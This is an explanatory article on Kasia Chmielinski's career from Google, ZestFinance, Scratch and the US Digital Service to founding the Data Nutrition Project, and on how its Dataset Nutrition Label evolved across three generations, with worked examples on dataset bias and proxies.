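# Kasia Chmielinski: career from Google and the US Digital Service to the Data Nutrition Project

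## From physics to Google, Scratch and the US Digital Service (to 2018)

Kasia Chmielinski is an American technologist who co-founded the Data Nutrition Project in 2018. The small non-profit designs the Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary of a dataset's contents, suitable uses and flaws. The label is for people about to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the dataset. Chmielinski, who uses they/them pronouns, has also worked for Google, the MIT Media Lab, the White House, McKinsey & Company and the United Nations, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Kasia Chmielinski*.

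Interest in Chmielinski's career comes mostly from the Data Nutrition Project's label. Chmielinski approached bad data as a product manager, the person on a software team who works out what to build and for whom. By 2018 they had worked on consumer loans, a programming website for children and the federal government's computer systems. The order of these jobs is clear, but only the move into government, in autumn 2017, has a published date.

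### Physics and Google

Chmielinski has a physics degree from Harvard, according to Pendo's speaker biography *Kasia Chmielinski*. Before graduating, they "dabbled in architecture and engineering" at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, according to the guest notes of TeacherCast, a podcast for teachers. No graduation year is public. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Kasia Chmielinski*, a biography for a 2023 residency, describes almost two decades of work on software, which suggests they started in the mid-2000s.

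In a 2020 interview for the Product Momentum Podcast, *Is What I Am Building Ethical?*, Chmielinski said they left physics partly because some of the careers open to a physicist did not fit what they wanted to do with their life. They also thought that they could do the equations but could not explain to anyone why the work mattered. Later in the interview, they argued that a tool is neither good nor bad until someone has a specific purpose for it, since the same physics principles drive nuclear power and nuclear weapons. For that reason, they doubted that any checklist could certify a product as ethical.

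Accounts of their next job, at Google, differ. In the U.S. Digital Service's question-and-answer profile *Kasia Chmielinski*, they described "a hard turn into Communications", followed by several years of learning about policy and media abroad. Later biographies emphasise product work. Pendo's says they held "product leadership positions" at several employers, including Google, and brought Android, Google's phone operating system, to Europe. The Rockefeller Foundation's says only that they supported the European rollout of Google products adapted to a country's language and market. Stanford PACS's *Kasia Chmielinski* (2023), a profile from Stanford's centre on philanthropy and civil society, describes the Google job simply as product management.

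Chmielinski's own account is the better evidence because it explains why they left Google. They told the Product Momentum Podcast that Google sometimes brought them in at the last minute to write the message for a product that did not suit the place where the company planned to launch it, a problem no message could fix. They left to have a say while products were still taking shape, which would be an odd reason for someone who already managed products. TeacherCast's title for the job, "product communications manager", probably shows how the accounts came to differ. Someone has to present a phone system or a local version of a website to the press and the public in each country, and a later biographer could easily shorten that to product work.

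### ZestFinance and the scoring of borrowers

Chmielinski left for ZestFinance, a West Coast lending start-up later renamed Zest AI, where they were the founding product manager. On the podcast they recalled being the first product person "but also everything else", and then building up the product side as the company grew. They have given no dates for this job either. In *Prosperity, Fairness, and AI Work Hand-in-Hand*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Zest AI's chief executive, Mike de Vere (2024), dated the company's lending technology from 2009. A founding employee therefore probably joined that year or soon after.

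ZestFinance wanted to lend to the underbanked, people who make little use of banks. Conventional American credit scores, the best known of which is FICO's, depend largely on how a person has handled earlier debts. Somebody who has never had a loan or a credit card has almost no history to score, so a lender may turn them down simply for lack of evidence. According to the company's own description in HireVeterans' *ZestFinance*, a page on a job board, traditional underwriting (the decision whether to lend and on what terms) used a handful of variables, while ZestFinance analysed thousands.

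A machine-learning model of this kind learns from a table of past loans, called its training data. Each row lists facts about one borrower and whether they repaid. The software searches for combinations of facts that went with repayment and gives each a weight. The model then uses the same kinds of facts about a new applicant to estimate how likely they are to repay. An applicant with no credit history can still get a score based on the other facts.

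For some years the company also lent money itself. It made online loans under the names ZestCash and Basix, according to GW Law's *Jeanine Percival Wright*, a biography of its general counsel. In 2014 one of its data scientists told the podcast Data Skeptic that a small instalment loan was the core product. A lender can add a row to its own table each time a borrower repays or defaults, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. If earlier lenders refused some kinds of people more often than others, the table has few rows for those people, and a model has few examples of how they behave.

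Suppose that a table holds 10,000 past borrowers, 9,500 from one group and 500 from another, and that the model misjudges 5 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small one. It makes 475 mistakes in the large group and 150 in the small one, so its overall error rate is 6.25 per cent. That rate looks low, but the model is six times as likely to misjudge a member of the small group as a member of the large one. This is an example of bias, a systematic error in data or a model that makes results worse for some groups than for others.

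Deleting the column for race or sex does not fix the problem. American neighbourhoods differ so much in their racial make-up that a zip code can serve as a proxy for race, meaning a variable that stands in for another. Thousands of columns give a lender more ways to recognise good borrowers whom FICO would miss, but also more possible proxies. Chmielinski has stressed in later work that people who collect no demographic data cannot test for bias, according to the Stanford PACS profile. The lender in the example could not have calculated the 5 and the 30 per cent without knowing who belonged to which group.

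None of this is evidence against ZestFinance, and there appears to be no public finding of bias in the models from Chmielinski's time there. The company presented its methods as a remedy for unfair lending. US lenders may not discriminate against certain groups when they approve loans, and Harvard's D3 suggested in *Is FICO outdated?* that lenders could use ZestFinance's software to check that their models complied. De Vere told the House committee in 2024 that the company had more than 500 models in use and that they widened access to credit, though as chief executive he had an interest in saying so. When Chmielinski explained the origins of the Data Nutrition Project on the podcast in 2020, they did not single out ZestFinance, saying only that they had "always been adjacent to big data".

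### Scratch

Chmielinski next worked for Scratch, which had almost no budget. Scratch is a free programming tool from the MIT Media Lab, mainly for children aged 8 to 16, who make games, animations and stories by snapping together coloured blocks that each stand for an instruction. They can publish their work on the Scratch website and comment on one another's. MIT News' *Celebrating 10 years of Scratch* (2017) traced the idea to Seymour Papert, a founding member of the lab's faculty, who held that children learn best by constructing something they care about. Chmielinski found it unusual and appealing that the team had started with a philosophy of education and that Scratch was its latest embodiment.

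Chmielinski was Scratch's product lead, responsible in TeacherCast's description for "defining, designing, and managing the future roadmap". At first this included keeping Scratch online, because it ran on physical machines and could not add capacity automatically when more children logged in. Chmielinski told the Product Momentum Podcast that Scratch had about four million users when they arrived, and that the technical lead warned them the system could not support five million.

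That recollection helps date the job. MIT News reported more than 1.5 million registrations in May 2013, and *Scratch and Google Introduce Scratch Blocks* (Fernando and Chmielinski, 2016) put the figure above 11 million by May 2016. Scratch would have passed four million early in 2014 if it added the same number of people each month between those dates, or late in 2014 if it grew by a constant percentage, so Chmielinski probably joined that year.

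The 2016 announcement was about a joint project with Google, Chmielinski's former employer. Google had Blockly, a toolkit for building block-based programming languages, and the Scratch team knew how to design for children. Together they produced Scratch Blocks, free code that other developers could put into their own apps, so that a child who had learned one such app would find the next one familiar. In December, Fernando and Chmielinski (2016) reported in *Scratch Blocks update* that the two teams were working on "tinkerability", how easily a child can try something and change it.

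The larger job was Scratch 3.0, a complete rebuild. The existing version ran in a web browser, and the team of about 20 wanted to let children make projects on phones and tablets too. Chmielinski told MIT News in May 2017 that Scratch should work on every platform and in places with unreliable internet, and that it should start from what children already liked, such as music, dance or space. The new version came out in January 2019, more than a year after Chmielinski had left for Washington.

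According to Pendo's biography, Chmielinski "helped scale" Scratch from 4 to 30 million children in 160 countries. Both figures are real, but Scratch reached the second only after Chmielinski had joined the government in autumn 2017. Scratch had more than 18 million members in May 2017. Its co-creator Mitchel Resnick reported in *Mitch Resnick: The Next Generation of Scratch Teaches More Than Coding* (2019) that it had more than 30 million in January 2019 and was gaining a million a month. Steady growth between those dates would put membership at about 21 million when Chmielinski joined the government, but growth was speeding up, so the true figure was probably a little lower.

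A fivefold rise in roughly three years is still remarkable, and the rebuild Chmielinski led may well have helped the site grow after they left. But the count is of registered members, some of whom are adults. In the month of Resnick's article, MIT News put the number of children who had used Scratch at 35 million, in more than 150 countries. It is unclear how much of the growth any one person caused. Chmielinski told the podcast that Scratch had no marketing team and spread by word of mouth, so the product lead's achievement was mostly keeping up with the growth. Resnick did not treat membership as the goal. He wrote that Scratch's technology had spread much more easily than the ideas about learning behind it.

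### The US Digital Service

The US Digital Service (USDS) brought technologists into the White House for limited terms to repair the government's software. The Obama administration set it up in 2014, and in January 2025 President Trump renamed it the United States DOGE Service and made it the home of his Department of Government Efficiency. It was part of the Executive Office of the President and recruited largely from private companies, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Mina Hsiang*, a biography of its last head before the change. Staff stayed for one to four years, according to Chmielinski, and went wherever an agency lacked engineers, designers or product managers. Only some officials welcomed them. The software was sometimes so old that only one person still knew the language it used.

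Chmielinski joined in autumn 2017 and explained why in the U.S. Digital Service profile. Their family spans several races, faiths, levels of education and kinds of citizenship, and they had never thought of themselves as patriotic. After the 2016 election they felt an obligation to bring that experience into government. They called it intersectionality, a term for how such identities overlap in one person's life. They argued that responsible decisions about complex matters must involve people who represent those affected. Similar reasoning applies to a loan dataset with too few rows from one group, though Chmielinski did not make that comparison in the profile.

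Two projects stand out in the profile: the over-prescription of opioids and the visa process for migrant farmworkers. Later biographies add that Chmielinski advised on data pipelines, the steps that move records from the people who collect them to the people who use them. This could matter for the main American visa for seasonal farm work, because an employer's application goes through the Department of Labor, then Homeland Security and then the State Department, and each needs information that another already holds. The profile describes the opioid work in terms of prescriptions, while the biographies from Pendo and the Rockefeller Foundation mention data on overdoses. Chmielinski may have worked on both. No public account gives a measured result for either project, such as a shorter wait for a visa.

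Chmielinski's most concrete example of influence is a report they wrote with colleagues. Nobody acted on it for months. Then its content appeared in a regulation, and officials called in the team to deal with the technology required by the text the team had written. Chmielinski named neither the report nor the regulation, so outsiders cannot check how much of the wording survived. The story fits Chmielinski's description of the hardest part of the job, which was less the technology than combining career officials' long experience with newcomers' suggestions. Ideas also had to be able to outlast the people who brought them.

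They had meant to stay for a few months but were still there almost a year later, when they wrote the profile. They planned to take what they had learned about government back to private industry, and SXSW's *Kasia Chmielinski*, a speaker biography for the 2019 festival, lists them as a product manager in healthcare analytics at McKinsey. The Data Nutrition Project had begun in the meantime, out of a 2018 fellowship at Harvard and MIT.

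## Founding the Data Nutrition Project and building the first label (2018)

The fellowship was Assembly, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The first round, in 2017, dealt with digital security. The second, according to the center's *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!*, dealt with AI. Assembly's founder, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, wanted to recruit people from industry, partly because, he said, "companies often have access to better data than we do" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

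### Assembly and the founding team

The second round began on 22 January 2018 with 21 participants. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, it consisted of two weeks of design and team-building, a course on the ethics of AI and twelve weeks of development. Participants formed their own teams and chose their own projects, a process Chmielinski called "controlled chaos" in the MIT Media Lab's *Inside the R&D of AI ethics*. At the end, they presented their results to an advisory board.

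Chmielinski still worked at the US Digital Service when the programme began. Assembly's biographies give the backgrounds of the four other participants who joined them on the data project. Sarah Holland worked on public policy at Google and had negotiated consumer-protection bills as an adviser in the US Senate. Ahmed Hosny, a former architect, applied machine learning to medical images at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Joshua Joseph had used machine learning mostly in finance. Sarah Newman was an artist at metaLAB, a Harvard research group. Matt Taylor, an engineer from the Scratch team, was in the same cohort. The five thanked him in their paper, and he later co-wrote *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later version of the label.

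In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, Chmielinski recalled how the idea came about. The team was snacking on whatever food was lying around and discussing "found data", which people download from the internet with little means of judging its quality. They began talking about the Nutrition Facts label on American food packaging, and some of them had noticed that they now hesitated before eating something without one. They wondered whether a label for datasets could likewise lead people to expect an explanation even where none existed. After a "rapid 4-month build", they had a prototype and a white paper dated May 2018.

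In the TED talk *Why AI needs a "nutrition label"*, Chmielinski (2024) gave a more personal motive. According to VoiceTube's transcript, they had learned to build software for the typical user and took a long time to realise that they were not that user. Chmielinski is non-binary and mixed-race and wears a hearing aid, and they did not find people like themselves in the datasets they used. A system they built for health care repeatedly classified them as a "white, Eastern European lady". Such a mistake could affect a patient, because some estimates of disease risk take a person's background into account.

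Chmielinski did not date this episode or name the employer. In the talk, it comes just before the founding of the project, which suggests that one led to the other. But their known work on health care includes the job at McKinsey, which came after the fellowship, so the order is uncertain.

A later experiment shows how such a system can go wrong. On Science Friday's *How Imperfect Data Leads Us Astray* (2021), Chmielinski ran their name through several programs that guess a person's race. One used only their father's Polish surname, so it missed the Chinese side of the family and gave a 98 per cent chance that they were white. A second program, which also used their first name, put the chance at 50 per cent. A third used a zip code as well and gave no answer, probably because the combination was too rare. The health-care system may have failed for similar reasons, but Chmielinski did not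 explain how it worked.

### The case for a label

Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, argued that developers usually look for bias too late. If a model in use turns out to treat some group badly, the developer has to go back to the data, but by then the company has paid for the training and the model may already have done harm. The team wanted people to examine a dataset before committing to it.

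To find out how common that was, the team ran an anonymous online survey. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said they did some analysis of their data before building a model, and 74 per cent said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. Fifty-nine per cent relied mainly on experience and self-teaching, using sources such as blogs, papers and online forums.

The survey reached few people, and Americans and Europeans in the private sector were overrepresented. The team recommended a more rigorous survey, but Holland and colleagues repeated the same three figures in a later book chapter. The figures make it plausible that many developers improvise, but don't show how common this is across the profession. They are even weaker evidence of the "widespread interest" in better practices that the team inferred from them, because they describe what respondents did, not what they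 wanted.

There was better evidence that people read food labels. Congress made the Nutrition Facts label compulsory for many foods in 1990. In surveys cited by Holland and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of consumers said they looked at it when deciding what to buy, and about a third had stopped buying a food because of it. The "Daily Value", a benchmark that puts each nutrient in proportion, confused some of them. The team also had a precedent outside food, the "Privacy Nutrition Label" that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft had designed for websites' privacy policies. In tests, people found information faster and more accurately with it than with other formats.

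Most of this research concerns people who read labels. Someone also has to write a dataset label, and in 2018 dataset publishers, unlike food companies, were not required to label their products.

### The seven modules

The team built the Label from separate modules so that publishers could choose the ones that suited their data. Only the metadata module is required. The table gives the team's own ratings of how much manual work each module takes and how much it exposes the underlying data.

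| Module | What goes in | What the reader sees | Manual effort | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | A short fact sheet | High | Low |
| Provenance | Source, author and version history | Where the data came from and whom to contact | High | Low |
| Variables | A written description of each column | A glossary | High | Medium |
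| Statistics | The table itself | Commonest and rarest entries, averages, extremes, gaps | Low | Medium |
| Pair plots | Two columns chosen by the reader | Histograms and heatmaps | Low | High |
| Probabilistic model | The table and a statistical model of it | Charts of simulated data | Medium | High |
| Ground truth correlations | A column and an outside dataset, such as the census | A heatmap of correlations | Medium | High |

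In the team's design, a program called the label maker calculates the statistics and pair plots from the table, and the publisher supplies what the program can't, such as the written descriptions. A second program displays the label in a web browser, in black type on white like a food label, and lets readers choose which columns to compare.

Even a summary can reveal individual records. If a drug appears only once in a table of payments, any figure for that drug describes a single payment, and a plot of drugs against states shows which state the recipient works in. Holland and colleagues warned that an adversary could in theory use such distributions to approximate the original data.

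One of the paper's more ambitious suggestions was that a company might one day publish a label in place of a confidential dataset, so that outsiders could check for problems without seeing the records. However, metadata and provenance, which would be safe to publish, contain little that would help find bias. The module best suited to finding it, ground truth correlations, is among those that reveal the most about the data.

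### The Dollars for Docs prototype

The team used Dollars for Docs, a database from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, for its prototype. The team chose it because they wanted data about people and an owner who could answer questions about it. The database lists payments from drug and medical-device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The records came from a federal agency, and ProPublica had standardised the names of products and manufacturers.

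The published label describes a sample of 500 rows and 18 columns, in which 5.2 per cent of the cells are empty. Its statistics module shows that the sample is lopsided, with 200 rows for the blood thinner Xarelto and one for the heartburn drug Aciphex. The median payment is $14, but the mean is about $134 because a few payments are far larger, up to $5,000.

The statistics also show a problem that Holland and colleagues did not mention. According to the metadata, the data covers more than two years, but 495 of the 500 rows belong to the 2014 reporting year and the other five have no year, so the sample would be useless for studying how payments changed from year to year. A reader can discover this in a minute by comparing two modules, which is a good argument for the Label, but the reader has to think to compare them.

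A developer who wants to predict marketing spending by state can use the pair plots to chart payments against states. California and New York stand out. Both have large populations, so the developer would then have to adjust for population, which the team left to the user.

The probabilistic module uses BayesDB, an MIT program that infers the patterns in a table and generates artificial data with the same patterns. The team used it to estimate how likely payments were in each state for drugs with few rows in the data, such as the blood thinner Eliquis. The top states were similar across drugs, although New Jersey stood out for Xarelto. Artificial data can make a small sample easier to explore, but it adds no new observations.

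For the last module, the team compared the payments with the 2010 US Census. The 18 columns include the recipient's state but no zip code or information about race, so the team presumably took zip codes from fuller records. Payments correlated slightly positively with white zip codes and slightly negatively with rural ones. Spending per person followed a similar pattern. The correlations do not explain the pattern, which could come from where doctors practise or from how companies choose whom to pay.

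### How a correlation flags a proxy

The module calculates the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfect line, −1 if one falls in a perfect line as the other rises, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. The formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two values for each zip code, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and Σ means the sum over all zip codes. The five zip codes below are invented. Their average white share is 50 per cent, and their average payment is $6 per resident.

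| Invented zip code | White residents, % (x) | Payment per resident, $ (y) | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −40 | −4 | 160 |
| B | 30 | 6 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| E | 90 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 160 |

The products add up to 360. The squared x differences add up to 4,000 and the squared y differences to 40. Multiplying those two sums gives 160,000, whose square root is 400, so r is 360/400, or 0.9.

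A developer who saw that figure would know that payment per resident could act as a proxy for race. They could then drop the column or test whether the model made more mistakes in some zip codes than in others. The correlations in the actual prototype were only slight, so they were a reason to investigate further but not proof of a proxy.

A low r does not prove that a column is safe. Suppose the payments in the same five places were $10, $4, $2, $4 and $10. The positive and negative products would cancel, and r would be exactly 0. Yet the payments would still separate the mixed zip code in the middle from the two at the extremes, and a flexible model could learn that pattern. Comparing one column at a time will also miss cases where two weak proxies combine into a strong one.

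### Limits and proposed remedies

Holland and colleagues acknowledged that the Label could miss biased data, because complex models may find proxies that nobody expects. The team hoped to add modules as researchers invented better ways to detect these proxies. This was a sensible use of the modular design, but it gave developers in 2018 no extra protection.

The comparison data could be wrong too. The team uses "ground truth" to mean a dataset that people treat as objective and accurate. An error in it can make a harmless column look suspicious or a harmful one look safe. The team proposed labelling the comparison datasets as well and letting users comment on their faults. Such a label would alert readers to gaps in the census but not fill them. Chmielinski later said on Science Friday, while discussing another tool trained on census data, that the people missing from the data included recent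 immigrants and members of marginalised communities who were less likely to answer.

The team also limited the prototype to tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, which left out photographs and recordings. Software can misinterpret even a small table, for instance if zip codes appear under the heading "geographic area", so the team expected that some labels would need an expert in the field. It proposed prototypes for other kinds of data and hoped that each field would settle on its own set of modules.

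It remained unclear who should write the labels. The owner of a confidential dataset may be the only person able to describe it, but also has a reason to play down its faults. Holland and colleagues suggested that the provenance module name the label's author and their relationship to the dataset. They also considered a public body to set standards and a central archive of labels, which readers could reach through a symbol like the European Union's CE mark on products.

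A more basic gap was that the team had not tested the label with users. The prototype showed that very different modules could work together on one page, but the paper's larger claims, that developers would choose datasets faster and build better models, were still what the team called a hypothesis. Testing them would have required giving developers a choice of datasets, some with labels and some without, and comparing the models they built.

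### Datasheets and data statements

Other researchers were working on dataset documentation at the same time. In March 2018, two months before the Label, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues published a proposal that they revised in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2020). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset consists of written answers to questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is good for and who will maintain it.

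The two groups disagreed mainly about automation. The Label's designers wanted software to do as much of the work as possible. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets to be automated, because they hoped answering the questions would make creators think, ideally before collecting any data. They also worded the questions to discourage plain yes-or-no answers.

Each method can catch things that the other misses. A datasheet includes a question about whether the people in a dataset consented to its use, which cannot be calculated from the data. The 2018 Label had no place for that information, though the team was considering a privacy module. But a dataset's creators can only fill in a datasheet with what they know. If they have never compared their data with the census, they may not know that one of its columns is a proxy for race.

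*Data Statements for NLP*, then forthcoming, dealt with natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. According to Holland and colleagues, a data statement describes in words the populations a dataset represents. A developer can then check whether those populations match the system's future users. A program trained on adults' writing, for example, might do badly with teenagers. Holland and colleagues considered the Label complementary to both proposals.

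Datasheets included questions for creators about which tasks a dataset was and was not suitable for. None of the Label's seven modules had a space for this information, but the team reorganised later versions around it.

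## Redesigning the label around intended use (2018 to 2022)

When Assembly ended, Chmielinski and their colleagues turned the data project into a non-profit. Chmielinski told the Product Momentum Podcast in 2020 that the team was mostly volunteers who met on "nights and weekends". By then Chmielinski's day job was at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company.

### Health-care data at McKinsey

Chmielinski described the job in McKinsey's *Driving impact in healthcare*, an essay for potential recruits. They were the product manager for a large data platform on which McKinsey's consultants ran analyses for health-care clients. Engineers and designers built it in two-week cycles, with advice from doctors who still practised medicine for a few months of the year. Chmielinski found health care more "interesting, broken, and complicated" the more they learned about it.

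During the pandemic, the team introduced a second platform, which gave consultants worldwide daily and sometimes hourly Covid-19 data. Chmielinski wrote that it quickly produced analyses that would have taken clients a month, but they gave no example and were writing in a recruitment essay, a place to praise the employer's work. The Data Nutrition Project, which Chmielinski worked on in their spare time, also chose a Covid dataset to label in 2020, a state-by-state record of the American epidemic.

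In the same essay, Chmielinski wrote that during their years at the lending start-up ZestFinance they learned to weigh an algorithm's mathematical accuracy against its possible effects on society. That links the loan models to the later work on data more directly than anything they said on the podcast.

### Grants and fellowships

The redesign's main grant came from the Miami Foundation. Chmielinski and colleagues disclosed direct funding from it between July 2019 and December 2020, under a programme on the ethics and governance of AI, but did not give the amount. They described the foundation as a subsidiary of the Knight Foundation, a large American funder of journalism. Chmielinski had also been a Mozilla Open Leader, a participant in a training programme run by the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and was by then a fellow at the Digital Lab of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing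 organisation. Neither the Mozilla programme nor the fellowship had directly paid for the Label.

The date of the Consumer Reports fellowship is unclear. According to its profile of Chmielinski, Consumer Reports awarded them an Innovation Lab Fellowship in 2022. But the autumn 2020 paper lists them as a current Digital Lab fellow, and an earlier version of the project's website shows them on a Consumer Reports panel that December. In 2022 Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, listed the Digital Lab among the project's previous supporters. The most likely explanation is that there were two fellowships, one at the Digital Lab that had begun by autumn 2020 and another at the Innovation Lab in 2022. If there was only one, it must have started before 2022.

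### What practitioners asked for

After publishing the first Label, the team asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers about it. Chmielinski and colleagues reported three main responses. People use the same dataset for so many purposes that one fixed label cannot suit them all. Many data scientists want to deal with problems in their data but lack the time, the expertise or a tool for finding what matters. They also usually start with a business or research question and look for problems that affect it, rather than browsing.

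The paper does not report how many people the team interviewed or how it chose them, so it is hard to know how common these views are. The third response is easy to believe, though, because the 2018 Label showed the same modules to someone studying drug prices and someone studying doctors' incomes, who each had to work out which figures mattered.

Chmielinski had also come to see a limit in the comparison with food. They told the Product Momentum Podcast that it was hard to put the same label on every dataset, the way a candy bar, a muffin and a bag of chips can share one. In an essay for Consumer Reports about a year later, they compared the new version of the label to the warning that a food contains gluten or an allergen. Such a warning matters a great deal to some shoppers and not at all to others, and somebody has to decide beforehand which dangers to warn about.

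### How the second-generation Label works

The team published the new design in late 2020 as a web page with three panes. The first, the overview, has a row of nine badges with answers to standard questions, according to the Data Nutrition Project's guide to the Label. Some of the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether the dataset has had an ethical review, concerns people or has a row for each individual. Other badges show the type of licence, the source of funding or how often the owner updates the data.

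In the second pane, the reader chooses a use case, the purpose for which they want the data. They then choose a "prediction", the statistical task that would serve that purpose, which was later renamed the modelling objective in the guide. For example, one objective for a collection of skin photographs is to diagnose a lesion from an image. Once the reader has chosen both, the page shows the notices that apply to that combination and colours them as follows.

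| Colour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Useful information that needs no action | Background facts about the dataset |
| Yellow | A problem with a known remedy | A restriction on use, which the reader can handle by obeying the licence |
| Red | A problem with no known remedy | Missing data |

The colours therefore show whether a reader can fix a problem, not how much harm it could do. A serious flaw with a simple fix would be yellow, and a trivial gap that nobody can fill would be red. A hurried reader used to traffic lights could easily mistake the colours for a ranking of harm. The guide deals with harm separately, using a "Potentials for Harm" tag for alerts about particular communities, such as alerts involving race or gender.

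The third pane holds written answers about the dataset's description, composition, provenance, collection and management. Many of the questions come directly from *Datasheets for Datasets*, the written questionnaire that had been the Label's main rival in 2018. The software automatically turns some of the answers into green notices. Whoever makes the label writes the other alerts and chooses which use cases to include. The Data Nutrition Project did this for the first examples with the datasets' owners and with experts in each field.

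Chmielinski and colleagues were working on three sets of labels in 2020. One covered the Covid Tracking Project's state figures, published by *The Atlantic*. They were working with the housing group JustFix.nyc on another, which covered evictions and housing complaints in New York City. The third covered two collections of melanoma images and involved Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York.

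### Counting rent-stabilised homes in New York

Chmielinski used the New York label as an example in their Consumer Reports essay. The label covers taxbills.nyc, an open dataset, and one suggested use of the data is to predict how many rent-stabilised homes the city has, meaning homes where the law limits rent increases.

A developer who chooses that use sees an alert that some of the counts are estimates. In a plain table, an estimated 20 looks the same as an exact 20, so someone who only downloaded the file might never notice. The label explains how to find the estimates so that the developer can remove them if necessary. This would be a yellow alert under the guide's rules because there is a known remedy.

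Whether the remedy works depends on the developer's question. Suppose that a dataset covers 1,000 buildings. The figures below are invented.

| Type of count | Buildings | Homes in the dataset | Homes in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 800 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Estimated | 200 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 |

A developer who ignores the alert gets a total of 20,000, about 11 per cent too high. One who removes the estimates and adds up the rest gets 16,000, about 11 per cent too low. A third could remove them and multiply the average for the remaining buildings, which is 20, by 1,000, but this gives 20,000 again. Removing the estimates helps only if the buildings that had them resemble the others, and here they have half as many stabilised homes on average.

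The alert is still valuable. Without it, a developer who trained a model on the full table would not know that the model had partly learned somebody's estimation method instead of the facts about the buildings. The alert at least lets them ask why some buildings have no exact count.

### What the redesign gave up

The second-generation Label replaced most of the calculated statistics and charts in the 2018 version with written information. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledged the change and said they would probably bring quantitative modules back. Until then, the Label had the same weakness as datasheets: the people writing it could warn only of problems they already knew about.

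Datasets that keep changing were another difficulty. The team dated each label and argued that most of its content would stay valid as long as the columns and use cases stayed the same. That is reasonable for a licence or a collection method but less so for Covid figures. The team conceded that problems with new and fast-changing data might not emerge until later versions.

The team could not label confidential datasets because it had no access to them. It used open datasets for its examples and considered software that would generate labels automatically. By about 2024, according to the Data Nutrition Project's website, it was also offering to work with the owners of proprietary datasets to produce certified labels.

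No list of use cases can be complete either. A developer with an unlisted purpose gets no alerts designed for it and may be reassured by their absence. The guide's advice to consult an expert in the field in such cases is sound, but many of the practitioners who asked for a better tool did so because they lacked time and expertise.

Chmielinski and colleagues also worried that an owner might use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset, making it look responsible despite known faults. They considered this impossible with the version they had but possible with later ones. They did not explain why, but it was probably because the team still made every label with the owners and could object to omissions. The team would lose that control once other people could make labels on their own.

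### The third generation and the label maker

The project wanted that because a few volunteers could label only a tiny share of the world's datasets. The 2020 paper announced a form-like tool for making labels, planned for 2021, but the tool took longer. According to *Data Nutrition Project*, a Consumer Reports page about Chmielinski's fellowship, the trial version of the Label Maker was due in early 2023 with the third-generation Label. The project's website dates the third generation to 2022, which probably refers to the finished design.

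The new version puts more on one screen. A bar across the top introduces the label, and basic facts about the dataset run down the left side. On the right, a table of intended and high-risk use cases sits above a list of "inference risks", the ways someone could draw wrong or harmful conclusions from the data. Listing high-risk uses partly addresses the problem of unlisted purposes, since a reader can see what the label's author would advise against. The page for the New York dataset also has the badges from the second generation.

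Labels written by people outside the Data Nutrition Project need some check, and as of about 2024 the project was still refining its validation process. It had published the code for the Label but not yet for the Label Maker.

The second generation of the Label brought the project its best-known prize, the 2022 Ars Electronica Award for Digital Humanity. Ars Electronica's citation described the Label as a way to evaluate datasets quickly and mentioned the team's educational work, including a children's book and a podcast. It credited Chmielinski as project lead, Sarah Newman as research lead and Matthew Taylor as technical lead. The award recognised the Label's idea and design, and is not evidence that developers had made better models because of it.

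### How many labels exist

There appears to be no public count of labels or of the people who consult them. The project and its partners name only a handful of examples, including the drug-payment prototype of 2018, the Covid, housing and melanoma datasets of 2020, and a collaboration with Microsoft Research on ASL Citizen, a dataset of American Sign Language. An undated case study, *Dataset Nutrition Label*, also describes labels on rare diseases, made with a group of hospitals, and plans for 10 to 20 more on popular Harvard datasets. It puts the number of publicly available datasets in the millions.

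*Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025) discusses the Label among the notable proposals for dataset documentation, while criticising existing schemes for covering few risks beyond some categories of bias. Researchers therefore know about the Label, but this doesn't show whether developers read a label before choosing data. According to Consumer Reports, the project still planned to study the Label's usefulness and legibility with data scientists in 2023.

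### Whether documentation changes what people notice

No published experiment appears to have tested the Label. The closest is a test of datasheets by Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task with several ethical problems built into it. In the task, a jewellery chain wanted to detect faces in its shops, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide, while thinking aloud, whether and how to use a set of 171 photographs. Boyd had deliberately made the set unbalanced, with about 71 per cent of the pictures appearing to show men and 89 per cent white people.

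Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. Seven of those 11 (64 per cent) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 (33 per cent) who had no datasheet. The difference is large, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had made no difference, seven or more of the 11 engineers who raised a problem would still have been in the datasheet group by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

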